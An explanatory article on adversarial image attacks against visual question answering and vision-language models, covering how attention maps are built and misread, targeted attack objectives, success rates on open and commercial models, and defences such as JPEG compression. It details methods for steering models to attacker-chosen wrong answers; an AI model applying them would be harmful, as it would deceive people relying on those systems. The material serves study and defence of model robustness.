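# Adversarial attacks on visual question answering and what attention maps show about wrong answers

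## Visual question answering and how an attention map is made

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a question about an image. A typical input is a photograph of a pizza with the question "How many slices of pizza are there?", and the output is usually a word or two. One use is helping blind people find out what is around them.

Many visual question answering (VQA) models compute a weight for each part of the image while producing an answer. An attention map shows these weights as a heatmap over the image, and people often take it as a record of which parts the model used. This interpretation matters most when the answer is wrong. Researchers can deliberately cause wrong answers by making changes to the image that are too small for a person to notice, and the attention map may make such an answer seem credible.

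### The task and its score

*VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) introduced the dataset that shaped later work. It contains 204,721 photographs and 50,000 clip-art scenes, with three questions for each. Crowd workers were asked to write questions that any human could answer from the picture but that would stump a "smart robot". Ten other people answered each question, and about 89% of the answers were single words.

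The ten answers supply the score. If *n* of the ten people gave the same answer as the model, then

accuracy = min(*n* / 3, 1)

so agreement with three people earns full marks. *StaR-KVQA* (2025) still uses this formula. The official scoring code, as VQA's *Results Format Overview* explains, leaves out each of the ten people in turn and averages the ten results. An answer that only one person gave therefore scores 1/3 nine times and 0 once, which averages to 30%. Jolly, Pezzelle and colleagues (2018), in *The Wisdom of MaSSeS*, list the full scale: 30% for one match, 60% for two, 90% for three and 100% for four or more. For a question about how some vegetables were cut, "diced" scored 100%, "cubed" 60% and "with knife" 30%.

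Whether an answer is wrong is thus a matter of degree. An attack that turns "diced" into "cubed" lowers the model's score by 40 points, though most people would not call the new answer a mistake. The score can also be too generous. Jolly and colleagues show a question on which "yes" earned full marks although more people had said "no". All ten people agreed on only 35% of the questions in the first VQA dataset. Answers must match word for word after some clean-up of capitals, articles and punctuation, and the survey *Visual question answering* (2025) points out that plain matching can mark "dog" wrong where the reference answer is "dogs".

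A model can also score well without using the image. *A Comprehensive Survey on Visual Question Answering Datasets and Algorithms* (Kabir, Haque and colleagues, 2024) reports that "yes" was the answer to 55.86% of the yes/no questions in the first dataset, and that "2" was the most common answer to questions about numbers. A model that learns such patterns has a language prior, a tendency to answer from the wording of the question and the training data, whatever the image shows. The second version, VQA-v2, counters this by pairing similar images that have different correct answers to the same question. A model computes attention weights for every input, so an attention map can be made even for an answer that came from the prior alone.

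### One layer of attention over image regions

The early evidence comes from networks of 2016 to 2018 with a single attention layer. *Multimodal Compact Bilinear Pooling for Visual Question Answering and Visual Grounding* (Fukui, Park and colleagues, 2016) describes one of these, usually called MCB, which won the 2016 VQA challenge. An image network turns the picture into a grid of feature vectors, lists of numbers that encode what each location contains. A language network turns the question into another vector. MCB combines the question vector with each location's vector to compute a weight for that location, then takes the weighted sum of the location vectors. It combines this sum with the question vector again and picks one of 3,000 possible answers.

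*Tips and Tricks for Visual Question Answering* (2017) writes this mechanism, soft attention, in three lines. For image regions with feature vectors *v*₁ to *v*ₖ and a question vector *q*:

*aᵢ* = *w* · *f*(*vᵢ*, *q*)  (a score for each region)

*αᵢ* = exp(*aᵢ*) / Σⱼ exp(*aⱼ*)  (softmax: scores become weights)

*v̂* = Σᵢ *αᵢ* *vᵢ*  (the weighted sum)

Here *f* is a small learned network and *w* is a learned vector. The attention weights *αᵢ* each lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1.

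If four regions have scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0, their exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 1, which add up to 12.11. Dividing each by the total gives weights of about 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08. The rest of the network receives a weighted average of the region vectors, in which the first region has about 61% of the weight.

Softmax responds only to the differences between scores, so four equal scores of 0 and four equal scores of −50 both give each region a weight of 0.25. An attention map therefore cannot show that the whole image is irrelevant to the question. Each region contributes *αᵢ* multiplied by *vᵢ* to the blend, so even a heavily weighted region adds very little if its features are close to zero.

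Fukui and colleagues added the attention layer to raise accuracy, and any explanatory value it has is a by-product. Attention raised accuracy from 59.83% to 62.50% with their method of combining image and question, but made almost no difference with plain concatenation of the two vectors (58.40% without attention, 58.36% with it). Some networks of the period computed several maps, or "glimpses", at once. In *Show, Ask, Attend, and Answer* (2017), the glimpses differ only because of their random starting values, so a figure that shows just one leaves out others that are equally part of the model's attention.

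### Many layers and many heads

Today's systems are vision-language models (VLMs), which are language models that also take images. *MLLMs Know Where to Look* (Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues, 2025) describes how these models process a question. An image encoder divides the picture into an *N* × *N* grid of patches and produces a vector for each. A connector converts these vectors into image tokens, which have the same format as the tokens that stand for pieces of text. The language model receives the image tokens followed by the question and generates the answer one token at a time.

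Each transformer layer in the language model has many attention heads, and each head runs its own version of the three lines above. *WISH* (Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula as *A* = softmax(*QKᵀ* / √*dₖ*). Every token position has a query vector (a row of *Q*) and a key vector (a row of *K*), both of length *dₖ*. The score between two positions is the dot product of one's query and the other's key, and softmax turns each position's scores into weights.

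LLaVA-1.5, an open model used in much of this research, produces far more attention weights than MCB. It has a 24 × 24 grid, which gives 576 image tokens, and 1,024 heads across its 32 layers, so each answer token has 1,024 separate sets of weights. The heads also spread their weight over the question and any words the model has already generated, so the image receives only a share. All the image information MCB used passed through the weighted sum, but a VLM can move image information into the question tokens in an early layer and read it from there later. The weights that run directly from the answer to the image don't measure this indirect route.

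### How to draw the heatmap

Someone who wants a single picture from all this has to make a series of choices.

The first step in making an attention map is to choose which part of the answer to map. Zhang and colleagues use the position from which the model generates the first token of its answer. *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) instead averages over the answer's content words. *LVLM-Interpret*, by Ben Melech Stan, Aflalo and colleagues (2024), lets the user click on a word, such as "yellow" in "The man's shirt is yellow". Averaging over the whole sentence can obscure the map for "yellow" with the maps for the other words. Even small words can have maps that highlight an object. Wahba and colleagues found that their map for the "a" in "a horse" already highlights the horse.

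The next step is to combine the heads, usually by averaging all of them. This weights every head equally, although some contribute much more than others. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (2026) compares three maps for the same phrase. The average over all heads concentrates on the object the phrase describes, as does the average over just 20 selected heads, but the average over all the remaining heads largely misses it. *RECAP* (2026) similarly reports that ten heads, at most 4% of the total, carry at least 53% of the signal from attention that returns to the image during reasoning. Averaging can therefore dilute a few informative heads with hundreds of others, and it hides any disagreement among them. Selecting heads by how much weight they put on the image does not easily solve this, since *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025)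 found no significant correlation between that weight and a head's estimated contribution to the answer.

The choice of layer raises the same problem. Zhang and colleagues used a small held-out set of questions to choose one layer, which was layer 14 for LLaVA-1.5. *Patch-wise semantic enrichment via residual rotation for vision-language models* (2026) averages four layers. A reader who sees only layer 14 cannot tell whether layer 20 highlights something else. If the person drawing the map picks the layer that best matches the object in the question, the match is partly a result of that choice.

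Whoever draws the map then keeps the weights on image tokens and discards those on text. The *Stage-wise* method rescales the remaining weights to sum to 1, so a model that puts 5% of its attention on the image can produce the same map as one that puts 60% there. Ben Melech Stan and colleagues show a case where knowing that share would have been informative. Given the same photograph of a garbage truck, LLaVA answered that the door was open or closed depending on how they phrased the question. Scores comparing text with image showed that the text mattered more, which a heatmap of the image alone cannot show.

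The remaining weights must then be mapped back to their places in the image. In LLaVA-1.5 each image token corresponds to one patch, so this takes no extra work. Other models, such as BLIP-2, have a connector that blends all the patches into a fixed number of tokens. Zhang and colleagues handle these models by multiplying two sets of weights, from answer to token and from token to patch. *Paying More Attention to Image* (2024) describes tracing such tokens back to patches as challenging, and the product of two averages is a less precise estimate than a direct reading. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision has separate cross-attention layers for the image. *Anatomy of a Feeling* (2025) uses these to draw one heatmap per layer from 1,600 image tokens, each covering 14 × 14 pixels.

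Rescaling for colour has the largest effect on what a viewer sees. The common method, min-max rescaling, subtracts the lowest value in the map from every value and divides by the range, so the lowest value becomes 0 and the highest 1. The table applies it to the four regions from before and to four regions whose scores hardly differ.

| Region | Score | Weight | Rescaled | Score (faint case) | Weight (faint case) | Rescaled (faint case) |
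|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.610 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.253 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.225 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.251 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.083 | 0.00 | 0 | 0.248 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.083 | 0.00 | 0 | 0.248 | 0.00 |

In the faint case the network attends almost equally to the four regions, yet region 1 is the same full red as before. *Patch-wise semantic enrichment* notes that it rescales each map separately, so the colours show how attention is divided within one map but cannot be used to compare how much two models rely on the image. The same caution applies to maps from before and after an attack, unless they share one colour scale.

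The last step is to enlarge the grid to the size of the image and lay it on top, half transparent. Ben Melech Stan and colleagues enlarge their maps by bilinear interpolation, which fills in each pixel by blending the nearest grid values. For LLaVA-1.5, this turns 576 values into a map of 336 × 336 pixels. The map looks smooth and seems to follow the outline of an object, although the original grid has only one value for each 14 × 14 block of pixels.

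### Raw attention and maps that use gradients

A map made this way shows raw attention. *AnswerMap* (2026) states the main objection to it, which is that a weight records how much the model read from a position, but not necessarily how much that position affected the final answer. Some tokens, known as attention sinks, receive a large weight although their content has little to do with the question. Zhang and colleagues reduce their effect by computing a second map for the instruction "Write a general description of the image." and dividing the first map by it, which lowers the values at positions with a high weight under both prompts. They call the result relative attention.

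Another correction uses gradients. The gradient of the answer's probability with respect to an attention weight measures how much that probability would change if the weight changed slightly. In their gradient-weighted version, Zhang and colleagues set negative gradients to zero and multiply each weight by its gradient. Suppose the gradients for the four regions are −1, 0.5, 2 and 0. The products are 0, 0.11, 0.17 and 0. Region 1, which had the largest weight in the raw map (0.61), falls to zero, and the peak moves to region 3.

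Other methods use gradients differently. Wahba and colleagues first use them to estimate which heads matter for a given word, which left 71 of the 1,024 heads when the word was "sheep". They then use the gradients as the map, without multiplying them by the weights. *LVLM-Interpret* makes its relevancy maps by passing relevance scores backward through the layers from the output to the image.

Gradient maps come closer to showing what influenced the answer, but they can still miss important evidence. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, so when one weight is already close to 1, the gradient can be almost zero even though removing that connection would change the answer. Setting negative values to zero also removes the positions that lower the model's confidence in its answer. If that answer is wrong, those positions may well include the evidence for the right one.

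### The vocabulary of attacks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, on purpose, so that the model gives a wrong output. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Fooling Vision and Language Models Despite Localization and Attention Mechanism*, state the condition for VQA precisely. Given a model *f*, an image *x*, a question *Q* and a target answer *yᵗ*, the attacker looks for an altered image *x*\* such that

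*f*(*x*\*, *Q*) = *yᵗ*  and  *d*(*x*\*, *x*) ≤ *B*

where *d* measures the distance between the two images and *B* is the largest change allowed. This is a targeted attack, because the attacker has chosen the wrong answer in advance. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong answer, so its first condition is only that the output differs from the correct one. That makes it easier to carry out, and easier to overstate under a score that gives 60% for "cubed".

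Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system. For attacking a VQA model, the most important part of that knowledge is the weights and gradients, which the attacker can use to calculate which pixel changes make the target answer more probable. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs. One black-box method is to build the adversarial image on a different model, whose weights are public, and hope that it also fools the target. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical kind and considers white-box attacks useful mainly for testing the worst case. It also recognises gray-box attacks, in which the attacker may know the architecture but not the weights, for example.

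Drawing an attention map requires much the same access to a model as a white-box attack. People who use a commercial model through its public interface normally cannot inspect the map, but an attacker with full access can read it and use it in computing the attack.

### Two kinds of justification and three questions about them

A model's answer can seem to be justified by an attention map, which people read as showing where in the image the answer came from, or by a written explanation, such as "The man is surfing because he is standing on a board in the waves." Kabir and colleagues describe datasets for training models to write these explanations. VQA-X contains 42,000 explanations written by people, and VQA-E contains 270,000 generated by a program.

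A written justification can make claims that anyone can check against the image, such as "the sign on the left is red". *AnswerMap* therefore goes too far in arguing that nothing in a sentence can be tested this way because a sentence names no explicit region. However, checking the claim doesn't show whether the sign's being red affected the answer. Written justifications and attention maps can also disagree. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) shows cases in which a model attends to the correct region but its text gives that region the wrong attribute.

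People often confuse three questions about either kind of justification. One is whether the justification is plausible, meaning that it looks right to a person. Researchers can test this for maps with the VQA-HAT dataset, by measuring how well a model's ranking of image regions correlates with human attention. *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* (2025) questions whether this comparison reveals much about models, because networks often reach decisions differently from people. A model that answers "red" to every question about a stop sign may still produce a map centred on the sign.

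The map alone cannot show whether the justification is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the answer depended on. To test this, a researcher has to cover the highlighted region (a deletion test) or block attention connections inside the model (attention knockout), and then see whether the answer changes. Wahba and colleagues describe the faithfulness of attention weights as still debated.

Even a perfectly faithful attention map does not necessarily distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If a model misreads a sign, its answer still depended on the sign, so a faithful map will highlight it just as it would for a correct reading. Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, tested three VLMs and found a correlation of 0.001 between how fragmented the map was and whether the answer was correct. Yet hiding the 30% of patches with the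 most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points in LLaVA-1.5 and by 11.3 in PaliGemma. Hiding any 30% of an image would probably lower accuracy somewhat, so these figures overstate the role of attention, but they do suggest that the models used those patches.

*Large Vision-Language Models Get Lost in Attention* (2026) did find a difference between right and wrong answers. The share of attention among image patches that ran through the region relevant to the question was 13.1% for correct answers and 4.2% for incorrect ones. The two results are compatible because Mann and colleagues measured only the shape of the map, whereas this measure requires boxes that mark the relevant evidence. A user deciding whether to trust an answer usually doesn't have those boxes.

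## Attacks that make the model give a chosen wrong answer

By 2017, researchers could make an image classifier output almost any label they chose. It was less clear whether this would work on a model that first locates the relevant part of an image, and one team had just reported that altered images that fooled classifiers did not fool object detectors. An attention layer might have given VQA models similar protection. Xu and colleagues tested this in a 2017 paper, presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2018, which they believed was the first study of adversarial examples against models that combine vision and language. Their attacks were white-box and changed only the image.

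### How the attack searches for an image

The condition for a targeted attack defines success, but it doesn't show an attacker which pixels to change. Xu and colleagues therefore replaced it with a single number, ξ, that a program can lower step by step. With their usual settings it is

ξ = −log *p*(target) + [*τ* + log *p*(current)] + 10 · max(0, *d* − *B* + 2)

Here *p*(target) is the probability of the wrong answer the attacker wants, and *p*(current) is the probability of the answer the model currently ranks highest. As before, *d* is the distance from the original image and *B* is the limit on that distance.

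The target term, −log *p*(target), is large when the model gives the target a low probability and falls towards zero as that probability approaches 1. The term in square brackets lowers the probability of the current answer, and it drops out as soon as the target becomes the most probable answer. The constant *τ* is the logarithm of the number of possible answers (about 8.0 for 3,000 answers) and only keeps the bracketed term from going below zero.

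Suppose a model gives "stop" a probability of 0.9 and "one way" 0.001, and the attacker wants "one way". The target part is 6.9 and the bracket is 7.9, so ξ is 14.8. If the probability of "stop" falls to 0.5 and that of "one way" rises to 0.4, ξ falls to 8.2. Once "one way" is the most likely answer, with a probability of 0.6, the bracket disappears and ξ is 0.5.

The distance part keeps the change small. Xu and colleagues measured *d* as the root-mean-square difference between pixel values, which run from 0 to 255, and set the limit *B* to 20. A distance of 18 or less adds no penalty, while a distance of 19 adds 10 and a distance of 20 adds 20. The unchanged photograph in the example has a total penalty of 14.8, so going over the limit is always worse than changing nothing. An earlier attack by Carlini and Wagner, designed for classifiers, penalizes any distance and so always favours images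 closer to the original. Xu and colleagues' penalty-free range leaves more room to raise the target's probability. The average distance in their experiments was still below 10.

The search itself is a loop:

1. Add random noise to the image, within the limit.
2. Run the model on the image and the question, and note its current answer.
3. If that answer is the target and at least 50 rounds have passed, stop.
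4. Otherwise, compute how ξ would change with each pixel, adjust the pixels slightly to lower it, and return to step 2.

The program stops searching after 1,000 rounds. Xu and colleagues also repeated the search from several random starting points and kept the best result. Because ξ does not involve the attention map, any change in the map is a side effect of changing the answer.

### Success rates on two models

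The attacks targeted MCB, which has a single attention layer, and N2NMN, a neural module network. N2NMN predicts a layout for each question and assembles a network from small modules to match it. Two questions about the same photograph can therefore pass through different networks, and Xu and colleagues wanted to know whether this would make the model harder to attack.

They built four sets of cases, each consisting of an image, a question and a target answer.

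| Test set | Cases | Question and target answer | Success on MCB | Success on N2NMN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 100 | Chosen by hand; the target is plausible but wrong for the image | 100% | 100% |
| VQA-A | 30,000 | 6,000 question-answer pairs from the dataset, each tried on 5 random images | 94.7–95.2% | 94.3–96.2% |
| VQA-B | 50,000 | 10 question-answer pairs, each tried on 5,000 random images | 9 of 10 pairs, from every image | 9 of 10 pairs, from every image |
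| Non-Sense | 500 | 100 questions with answers of the wrong type, each tried on 5 images | 7.8% | 4.6% |

Only the Gold set directly measures what most people would mean by fooling a model. Both models answered all 100 questions correctly on the original images, and the attack changed every answer to the chosen wrong one. In the two large sets, the question often had nothing to do with the image. For example, when Xu and colleagues asked "Why is the man wearing a head covering?" about one of the unaltered images, MCB answered "tennis". The 94–96% therefore measures how easily an attacker can steer the model to a given answer, not how often the attack changes a correct answer to a wrong one.

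The scoring was also strict in that only an exact match with the target counted as a success. When the target was "to left", both models answered "left" on all five images, and Xu and colleagues counted every answer as a failure.

The new objective made little difference to the success rate. Carlini and Wagner's attack also reached 100% on the Gold set and was less than one percentage point behind on VQA-A. The new objective did increase the models' confidence in the target answer, and nearly all the Gold attacks gave it a probability above 0.7. N2NMN typically gave the target a lower probability than MCB did, so its changing layout made the attack somewhat weaker but did not prevent the wrong answers.

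Although the attacks relied on full access to the target model, many of the images also fooled the other model. Xu and colleagues found that 79 of the 100 Gold images made for MCB also fooled N2NMN, and 60 of the 100 made for N2NMN fooled MCB. Both models took their image features from the same pretrained network, ResNet-152, which probably explains much of this transfer. An attacker who does not know which image network the target uses should expect lower success rates.

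### What the language prior prevents

The low success rates on the Non-Sense set show a limit that image classifiers don't have. Xu and colleagues took questions of five types, such as "What color" and "How many", and gave each a target answer that fits a different type. The attack nearly always failed. In a similar case, they tried to make MCB answer "partly" to "What animal is next to the man?". The altered image left the model with no clear answer. Its top choice was "yes", with a probability of 4.2%, followed by "middle" and "on wall".

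The likely reason is the language prior, because the attacker can change the image but not the question. To test this, Xu and colleagues asked each model "What sport is this?" about 5,000 ordinary images and counted how often it gave each answer. They then tried to make the model give each answer for one fixed image. The attack could produce every answer that had come up at least once, with a probability above roughly 0.1, and more frequent answers tended to reach higher probabilities. N2NMN gave a narrower range of answers than MCB, so it had fewer possible targets. The test used only one question and one attacked image, but it fits the rest of the results.

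The prior reflects the statistics of the training data more than the meaning of the question. On VQA-B, the only question-answer pair that failed on MCB asked why a girl was standing in a room with something in each hand, and its target answer, "playing wii", was plausible. The choice of image hardly mattered, since this pair failed from all 5,000 images on MCB but succeeded from all 5,000 on N2NMN. The pair that failed on N2NMN was "Who manufactured this plane?" with the target answer "japan". Xu and colleagues noticed that such hard pairs tend to be rare in the training data.

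The prior is a limited defence. It blocks answers like "partly", which a person would reject at once, but the attacker can still choose answers that people might believe.

### The stop sign that became a one-way sign

Xu and colleagues also compared attention maps before and after the attack. In their clearest example, the question is "What does this sign say?" and the photograph contains a stop sign and a street sign. On the original image, both models attend to the stop sign and answer "stop". On the altered image, which looks the same to a person, both attend to the street sign and answer "one way". Xu and colleagues suggest that the street sign draws attention because it is a long rectangular metal plate, like a one-way sign.

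In another example, the model's answer for a train changes to "bus" while its attention moves from the rails to the windows, which resemble those of a bus. In both cases the new attention map appears to support the new answer. Someone who saw the answer "one way" and a highlighted rectangular sign might well conclude that the model had misread the sign, and would have no reason to suspect that anyone had altered the image.

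This evidence consists of three images, each tested on two models (in the remaining image, a tennis racket becomes a "phone"). Xu and colleagues did not measure how often or how far the maps moved across the 100 Gold cases, so the examples show that a map can move under attack but not that it usually does.

The attention maps also don't establish that the shift in attention caused the wrong answer, although Xu and colleagues write as if it did. The altered pixels change the features of each region as well as the attention weights. The stop sign's features may have changed so much that the model would have answered "one way" even if its attention had stayed on the sign. To separate the two effects, someone would have to run the model on the altered image with the original attention weights and check whether the answer changed back.

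### Captions that change while the boxes stay

In the same study, Xu and colleagues also attacked DenseCap, a captioning model that proposes 1,000 boxes around parts of an image, ranks them by confidence and writes a short caption for each. They altered images so that DenseCap would still find the right boxes but give them a caption of the attacker's choice. In one altered image, it correctly located some plates but labelled them all "a window on a building". In four altered versions of another photograph, its top box surrounded the same tree, but the caption matched a different target in each version, including "head of a person" and "the water is calm".

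When the attack was tested with five target captions and 1,000 images, at least one of the model's top five captions resembled the target in 99.65% of cases. This criterion is loose, since only one of the top five captions has to be moderately similar in wording to the target. Exact matches were much less common, though three of the five target captions still appeared word for word as the top caption on more than half of the images.

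The two attacks had different goals, so their results don't show that attention is fragile and boxes are robust. DenseCap's training objective contains four terms for the boxes and one for the captions. Xu and colleagues paired the correct boxes with the false caption and minimised all five terms together, so the attack was designed to keep the boxes in place. The VQA attack put no such constraint on attention. The comparison does show that correct localisation doesn't guarantee a correct description, and that an attacker can choose to leave localisation intact. Other researchers soon used attention maps in the attack itself, as in *Attend and Attack* (2018), which uses the victim model's map to make the added noise more effective.

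### Targeted attacks on vision-language models in 2025 and 2026

Attacks on VLMs still follow the 2017 pattern, although the models now generate free text instead of choosing from 3,000 answers. In *Counterfeit Answers*, Pintore, Pintor and colleagues (2025) attacked two models that answer questions about scanned documents, with full access to both. The models' ordinary training loss stopped improving before the models gave the chosen answers, so the team replaced it with a loss that measures how far each target token trails the model's preferred token and is zero when the target token leads. Xu and colleagues' bracket does much the same for whole answers.

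Pintore and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the question in advance. This assumption is reasonable when a company automatically asks the same question about every invoice, but less so when a person types into a chatbot. When they tried to block correct answers to several questions at once, the effect did not carry over to questions they had left out of the search.

*Attention Hijacking* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that often still works when the question changes. During an ordinary attack, some attention heads in the middle layers gradually shift their weight from the question to the image. When the attack fails on a new question, this pattern has usually broken down. Wang, Liu and colleagues therefore added a term to the attack's objective that favours images that draw more attention per token than the text. On VQA-v2 questions, four open VLMs gave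 the attacker's exact reply in 92–99% of cases when the question was the one used in the attack, and in 59–87% when it was unrelated. A standard attack succeeded in only 4–25% of cases on unrelated questions. In a separate test on one model, removing the attention term cut success on unrelated questions from 99.6% to 14%.

A typical heatmap would not reveal this shift, because it leaves out the weights on text.

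The replies in this study included "Hello, Good morning." and "Could you please repeat your question once more?", neither of which answers a question about a picture. The language prior now looks like a much weaker obstacle than it did in 2017, when the figures were 7.8% and 4.6%. But the tests differ. A chatbot has learned to apologise or ask for clarification after almost any question, so some of the replies are less out of place than "partly" was for MCB. Wang and colleagues also allowed every pixel to change by up to 16 steps out of 255, and did not try mismatched short answers such as a colour for a "how many" question.

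An attack might change only one answer, or it might make the model answer as if it saw a different scene. Xu and colleagues checked only the question they had attacked, so they did not find out whether MCB, after answering "one way", would still have answered "yes" to "Is there a stop sign?". *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar, 2026) tested this kind of consistency on Qwen3-VL with 469 pairs of images. It counted an attack as a full success only if the model named the false object, confirmed that it was there and denied that the real object was there.

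Forcing a particular text output met this standard about 24% of the time, and a larger change to the image did not help. The model often named the false object but still acknowledged the real one. Making the image's tokens resemble those of a different image, position by position, worked better. With a limit of 4 steps per pixel, the model confirmed the false object in 80.6% of cases, and the attack fully succeeded in 38.2%. With a limit of 16 steps, full success rose to 72%.

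A partly successful attack can produce a convincing answer that mixes the attacker's chosen content with details from the original image. In one example, an altered photograph of a dog led the model to describe a tabby cat lying on the sunlit stone steps from the original picture. The reported success rates are for white-box attacks on images that were not compressed or resized afterwards, so they measure the model's sensitivity, not how well an attack would work in practice.

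**Attacks without access to the victim model.** These attacks can work through the image encoder, as in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), where one makes a VLM describe a military tank as an ambulance. For VQA, the most informative black-box results come from Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models via Intermediate Projector*. They used 1,065 cases from the GQA dataset that every open model they tested had answered correctly before the attack. For each image, they attacked the answer to one question, then asked about a different part of the image to check whether the model's other answers stayed correct. The attack could change each pixel value by at most 8 steps.

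The table gives their results for the version of the attack designed to preserve unrelated content. The last two columns show how often the attack still succeeded after a defence processed the image.

| Model | Chosen wrong answer | Unrelated question still correct | Chosen answer after JPEG compression | Chosen answer after a diffusion model cleaned the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 83.3% | 85.2% | 22.2% | 6.9% |
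| InstructBLIP | 85.8% | 86.0% | 21.0% | 6.1% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 66.9% | 74.2% | 17.9% | 10.4% |
| LLaVA | 65.5% | 76.7% | 13.7% | 5.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 52.4% | 83.4% | 9.7% | 6.6% |

For these five models, Cao and colleagues built each altered image with the same pretrained image encoder that the target model used, so the attacks relied on some knowledge of the target. Success rates were far lower on commercial models, whose encoders are not public. The same attack produced the chosen answer for 16.6% of 500 images on GPT-4 and 8.2% on Gemini 2.5. A simpler version did slightly better on Gemini, at 10.6%.

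Their example of a brown house is a useful counterpart to the stop sign. They altered the picture so that the model would answer "red" when asked the house's colour. After the attack, the attention map for "red" correctly highlights the house, even though the colour is wrong. This is again a single example, and the map comes from the public model used to build the attack, but it suggests that a VQA attack can change the answer while leaving attention on the right region, much as the attack on DenseCap left the boxes in the right place.

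Ordinary JPEG compression stopped most of these attacks, which matters because many websites compress uploaded images. Another defence, *PDA* (2026), rephrases the question several ways, splits it into smaller questions and combines the answers, on the reasoning that an attack will rarely change every answer. Its published examples include attacked VQA-v2 images for which it correctly names the kind of soup or the colour of clothing. Wang and colleagues' attack would be a harder test, since it still produced the attacker's chosen answer for 81–96% of rephrased questions.

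Most other results on commercial models come from tasks other than VQA. In image description, *SGHA-Attack* (2026) reports 26% targeted success on Claude 3.5, compared with 7% for an earlier method. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) tested whether small OpenAI models could tell if a picture and a text matched, and counted an attack as successful if it caused a wrong answer. Its best attack succeeded about 73% of the time on GPT-4.1 Nano and 72% on GPT-4.1 Mini, but 35% on the newer GPT-5 Nano and 50% on the newer GPT-5 Mini. The paper's attacks all used the same older public model to build their images. All the commercial models here date from 2025 or earlier, so these figures may not hold for models of late 2026.

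A model that can inspect an image more closely can still be fooled. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) describes a case where OpenAI's reasoning model o3 flagged the centre of an altered image as uncertain and zoomed in on it, yet still gave an answer close to the attacker's target. When each pixel could change by at most 16 steps, human participants judged only about 32% of the altered images to be altered.

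## Attacks that use the attention map to place the noise

Xu and colleagues let their search change any pixel and looked at the attention maps only afterwards, in cases such as the stop sign. In *Attend and Attack* (2018), Vasu Sharma and five colleagues instead fed the victim model's attention map to a second network, which determined where to add noise and how much.

### A network that draws the noise

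The victim was the model from *Show, Ask, Attend, and Answer*, which has a single attention layer. The attack is white-box and untargeted.

The "attend" half of the attack is the VQA model with its weights frozen. It takes the image and the question as input and computes attention weights over a 14 × 14 grid. The "attack" half is a small network that takes the attention-weighted image features. Its four layers enlarge the grid by factors of 2, 2, 2 and 4, which gives a 448 × 448 map with a change for every pixel. Adding this map to the original image produces the adversarial image.

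The team trained the small network to minimise

size of the noise − *λ* × error of the model's answer

where *λ* sets how much a wrong answer is worth compared with a faint change. Once trained, the network produces noise for a new image in one pass, whereas Xu and colleagues' search could take 1,000 rounds per image.

This objective does not reward moving the attention map. The map only affects the noise network's input. Where an attention weight is near zero, the features passed to the network are also near zero, so it receives little information about that location. In one example, which uses a question about the flowers in a vase, the noise is concentrated on the regions the model had attended to, and the answer changes from "roses" to "sunflower".

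The team compared the attack with four others, all adapted from image classification. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel once, by the same amount, in whichever direction makes the correct answer less likely. An iterative version takes many smaller steps, and a momentum version also carries over part of the direction from earlier steps. The fourth is Carlini and Wagner's attack. The table shows the model's accuracy under each.

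| Attack | Overall | Yes/no | Number | Colour | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.1% | 66.8% | 31.7% | 62.3% | 41.2% |
| FGSM | 47.9% | 65.0% | 30.0% | 45.4% | 35.0% |
| Iterated FGSM | 40.8% | 60.0% | 24.3% | 34.4% | 26.4% |
| Momentum FGSM | 41.6% | 60.7% | 25.0% | 35.5% | 27.1% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 48.9% | 65.1% | 31.5% | 38.2% | 39.6% |
| Attend and Attack | 33.4% | 37.0% | 30.9% | 12.8% | 36.6% |

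Attend and Attack lowers overall accuracy the most, but its lead comes entirely from yes/no and colour questions. Yes/no accuracy falls below chance. Accuracy on counting questions hardly changes, and the team concluded that the model is much harder to fool on them. The iterated attack did lower counting accuracy, from 31.7% to 24.3%, so part of the difficulty is specific to Attend and Attack. The language prior may also contribute, since a model that answers "2" by default will often keep doing so when the image changes.

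The breakdown by question type is only a rough guide, because it does not fit the overall figures. Carlini and Wagner's attack lowered accuracy by less than two points on every type except colour, yet overall accuracy fell by 12.2 points. For both results to be right, colour questions would have to make up about half of the test set, which is far more than seems likely.

The rival attacks may also have been weak versions. In Xu and colleagues' tests, Carlini and Wagner's method produced the chosen wrong answer in all 100 Gold cases, which is harder than causing just any wrong answer. Here it left four-fifths of the model's accuracy intact. The attacked models differ, but both had a single attention layer and image features from the same family of networks, so a gap this large suggests poor tuning.

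The comparison leaves out the most informative baseline, the same noise network with unweighted features as input. Without it, nobody can tell how much of the success comes from the attention map and how much from training a network to produce the noise.

### Why the effectiveness score is so high

The team also proposed the effectiveness-to-noise ratio, which divides an attack's success rate (the share of the original accuracy it removes) by its average noise. Attend and Attack removed 45.4% of the accuracy with noise of 0.0048, so its ratio is 0.454 / 0.0048 ≈ 94.58. Carlini and Wagner's attack scored 0.996, and the three gradient-sign attacks scored below 0.5.

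Attend and Attack's score, its success rate divided by its noise, is about 95 times Carlini and Wagner's. Its success rate is only 2.3 times as high (0.454 against 0.199), while its noise is about 42 times lower (0.0048 against roughly 0.2). Nearly all of the advantage comes from the lower noise. With noise of 0.2 and the same success rate, Attend and Attack would have scored about 2.3.

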